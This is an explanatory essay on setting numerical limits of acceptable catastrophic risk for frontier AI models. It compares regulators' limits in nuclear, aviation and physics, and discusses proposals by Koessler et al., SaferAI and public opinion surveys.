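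Kent started from British rules on radioactive waste, which he read as forbidding more than a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people. The world then had about 6 billion people, roughly a billion times as many, so a proportional limit on killing everyone would be about 1 in 10^15 a year. He also supposed that humanity might last another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at a time, each living for a century. That would be 10^17 future lives, about 10 million times the number of people alive now, which lowers the limit to 1 in 10^22.

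Kent concedes that the second step is controversial, partly because it is unclear who loses if future people never exist. The first step also depends on the starting point, since HSE's criterion gives a limit more than 1,000 times looser for a similar number of deaths.

### Whether anyone could check such a limit

Nobody can confirm any of these limits just by waiting. To be 95% confident that a yearly risk is below 1 in 100 million, an observer would need about 300 million years without a disaster. For 5 in 10 trillion, it would take about 6 trillion years, more than 400 times the age of the universe. Aviation regulators have a similar problem with their limit of 1 in a billion, but thousands of aircraft fly every day and engineers can test parts until they break.

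A developer would therefore have to support the figure with an argument. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows that doubt about such an argument can matter more than the calculated risk, as it did for the three safeguards.

Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of a million-death epidemic at 1 in 100 million. Suppose also that one in 1,000 such arguments has a serious flaw and that the real risk in those cases is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then:

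(0.999 × 1 in 100 million) + (0.001 × 1 in 10,000) = about 1 in 9 million

That is 11 times the proportional limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer lowered its calculated risk to 5 in 10 trillion, the overall risk would fall only to 1 in 10 million.

Physicists have faced the same problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10^40. A listener could reasonably have accepted that the collider was safe without believing that anyone's reasoning is reliable to 40 decimal places.

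Very strict limits are still useful when risk estimates are too rough to show that a model complies, because a rough estimate can still show that a model exceeds the limit. In the earlier example with three safeguards, the estimated residual risk ranged from 2 in 100,000 to 5 in 1,000 a year. If the scenario were an epidemic that killed a million people, even the lowest estimate would be 2,000 times the proportional limit.

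### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, considers how AI companies could use limits like these. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable likelihood of a given harm. Society cares about risk, but testers can measure a model's capabilities much more reliably.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would choose a limit on risk, trace the steps by which a model could cause harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Companies that set capability thresholds without this procedure may unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

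Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But the company may then be tempted to produce a low estimate. To limit this problem, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure. Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold should for now inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company that exceeds a threshold could have to notify a regulator with the power to veto the release.

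Any such limit also needs to state what it covers. American regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the old ones. An AI limit of 1 in 100 million for each model would allow a total of about 1 in 10 million if the industry released ten models a year. HSE avoids this problem by assessing everything one company runs on a site as a single activity.

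### SaferAI's measurable indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, sets out a more detailed method. The developer first states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period of time. It then chooses a key risk indicator as a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability. It also chooses a key control indicator, which is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of attacks they stop. Once it has fixed the tolerance and the risk indicator, the developer uses a risk model to determine how good the safeguards must be.

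Suppose experts estimate that, without safeguards, a model scoring 60% on a biology test would create a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a deadly epidemic, and one scoring 80% would create a 1-in-20 yearly chance. The table shows the share of attempts the safeguards would have to stop.

| Test score | Tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year | Tolerance of 1 in 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 99.9999% |
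| 80% | 99.8% | 99.99998% |

A developer might show that its safeguards stop 99% of realistic attempts, but to show with 95% confidence that they stop 99.9999%, it would need about 3 million attempts in a row without a failure. A very strict tolerance therefore pushes a developer towards keeping the dangerous ability out of the model, or letting very few people use it, because no test of a filter could provide enough evidence. Campos and colleagues say development must stop if the safeguards can't reach the required level.

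Their own example of a tolerance is much looser. It allows up to a 10% chance each year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, or about a 65% chance of at least one such attack over ten years. The damage might be minor, which is why a tolerance needs to specify severity as well as probability. The example is still one of the few numerical limits anyone has proposed, since the developers' frameworks described earlier contain none of this kind.

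### A separate ceiling for harm that money cannot repair

One way to apply these limits to AI is a rule with two parts, both of which a developer must satisfy:

- For losses that money can repair, the expected benefits must exceed the whole expected loss, including any part an insurer would pay, and the developer must show that victims would get their money.
- For harm that money can't repair, the yearly probability must stay below a ceiling that falls as the possible harm grows. Insurance and profits don't raise the ceiling.

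HSE's approach similarly sets a firm upper limit and compares costs and benefits below it. The table applies the rule to two imaginary models, using the proportional limit for a million deaths as the ceiling. It assumes that everyone trusts the estimates.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits a year | $2bn | $50bn |
| Expected repairable loss a year | $400m | $400m |
| Yearly chance of a million-death epidemic | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 10,000 |
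| Cost-benefit test alone, at $10m a death | Passes | Passes |
| Two-part rule | Passes | Fails |

Model B's epidemic risk is 100 expected deaths a year, or $1bn at $10m per death, so the model easily passes a cost-benefit test. It fails the two-part rule, and $100bn of insurance wouldn't change that. Under the first part of the rule, though, insurance can help show that a customer who loses $200,000 will get the money back.

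Money cannot compensate for even one death, but a near-zero limit on the probability of any death would rule out cars. The limit therefore has to be fairly loose for scattered deaths, where HSE's limits on individual risk are a reasonable guide, and much tighter for disasters that could kill thousands or millions. A permanent loss of political freedom cannot be measured in deaths, so Campos and colleagues suggest describing such a scenario in words and setting a maximum probability for it.

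### Expected value and the benefits forgone

The most serious objection to the ceiling is that it could lead to more deaths. Suppose a medical model would prevent 10,000 deaths a year but carry a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. The epidemic would cause an expected 1,000 deaths a year, so releasing the model would save 9,000 lives a year on average. The ceiling forbids the release, and the resulting patient deaths are as irreversible as deaths in an epidemic.

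Expected-value reasoning can support the ceiling when the harm is extinction. Suppose a model would prevent a million deaths a year but carry a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people. If we count only people alive now, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, and the release looks worthwhile. If we also count ten future people for every living one, the expected loss rises to 8.8 million lives a year, far more than the model would save.

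The case for a ceiling on disasters that humanity would survive has to rest on fairness. The people who die in the epidemic may have gained nothing from the model, and nobody asked them. Kent offers a useful test, which is to treat the expected deaths as certain. One published safety analysis showed only that the collider's chance of destroying the Earth was below 1 in 50 million, which allows for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved the experiment, despite its scientific value, if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. The test gives the ceiling less support in the case of the medical model, because governments do approve vaccines that save many people and kill a few.

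The rule therefore needs a narrow exception for cases where refusing permission would cause irreparable harm on a comparable scale. A model that could stop an ongoing epidemic might qualify, but one that would only earn $50bn would not. Someone other than the developer would have to grant the exception, since almost any company can describe its product as life-saving.

A ceiling also costs less to meet if it applies early. HSE applies a stricter standard when advising planning authorities on new housing near a chemical plant than it does to existing houses, because refusing permission is cheaper than protecting or moving people later. Likewise, a developer that knows the ceiling before training a model can plan around it, rather than risk having to abandon a model that cost billions.

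### Precaution and very small probabilities

A risk ceiling above zero avoids a contradiction in the stricter rule of forbidding anything that might conceivably cause a catastrophe. That rule would forbid both releasing a useful model and delaying it, since delay might also conceivably cause a catastrophe, for example by leaving the world without a vaccine.

Another worry is that people could block anything by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the problem doesn't currently arise for AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. It also answers the complaint that these probabilities aren't objective by pointing to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. The engineers who warned NASA beforehand had no large statistical trials to cite either, and NASA still had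 to decide whether to launch.

Recent estimates support the first reply. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds about 24 AI risks. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. With practical safeguards, five risks still exceeded 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. Spread evenly over five years, 10% is about 2% a year.

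That 2% is not directly comparable with the ceiling of 1 in 100 million, because the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100bn. A rich developer could pay $100bn, but nobody could compensate a million dead. Under the two-part rule, researchers would have to ask about deaths and financial losses separately.

Pascal's mugging could still become a problem if estimates fell. With a ceiling of 1 in 100 million, a critic could block a release just by asserting a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster. A regulator could require critics to explain how the model would cause the harm, as a developer's own threat scenarios do. But this would screen out dangers nobody has thought of yet, so the developer would also have to keep its estimated risk far enough below the ceiling to allow for them.

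### What risk the public would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. In the survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. A ten-year delay to advanced AI that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% had 80% support, and most respondents supported even a 50-year delay.

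Noetel contrasts these answers with forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The "4,000 times" in the title compares the risk from AI with the roughly 150 people a year who die on commercial flights, which implies about 600,000 deaths a year from AI. That figure is an average over possible futures, in most of which the catastrophe never happens. It is a fair measure of expected deaths, but it does not distinguish a steady number of deaths each year from a small chance of losing everything.

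The survey shows that many people would reject the levels of risk that forecasters discuss. It is much weaker evidence of where a ceiling should be, because someone who refuses a 1% risk might accept 1 in 10,000 or insist on 1 in 100 million. The answers on delay might also change if the question mentioned the people who could die waiting for better medicine.

American polls show support for AI rules but little urgency. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered, though the institute campaigns on the issue and chose the alternatives. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most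 important issues. People who really expected extinction would presumably rank AI higher, so answers to hypothetical questions about catastrophe may not show what voters would give up to avoid one.

In its guidance on nuclear power, HSE recalled that some experts had wanted to keep risk figures private because they thought ordinary people couldn't grasp the numbers and preferred to believe there was no risk. HSE disagreed and published an account of the risks. Publishing seems the better course for AI too, since voters can't judge a risk ceiling they haven't been told about.

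### Who should set the ceiling

Developers are poorly placed to set the limit on acceptable risk because they have a commercial interest in releasing their models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in all four. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both want regulators to do the same for AI.

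Scientists have sometimes decided such questions informally. Kent recounts a published interview in which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent found no calculation that could have produced the figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up. The wartime emergency might have justified an unusual risk, but the people exposed had no say in the limit and no way to know it existed.

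Physicists first described their bounds on the collider's risk as comfortable, then withdrew that description after Kent objected. Kent concluded that society should agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate. For AI, legislators could choose the risk ceiling after public consultation, and a regulator could turn it into capability thresholds and required safeguards, much as American nuclear regulators use safety goals to decide what plants must install.

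A regulator might set a risk limit so low that no capable model could pass, or give in to an industry that the government wants to promote. Legislators can at least replace a regulator that does either, and they can revise a published limit when the evidence changes. Until legislators set one, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public, publish their own risk tolerance and justify any large departure from what other industries allow. A company that accepted a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths would then have to explain why its limit was 10,000 times looser than the British limit scaled in proportion to the number of deaths.
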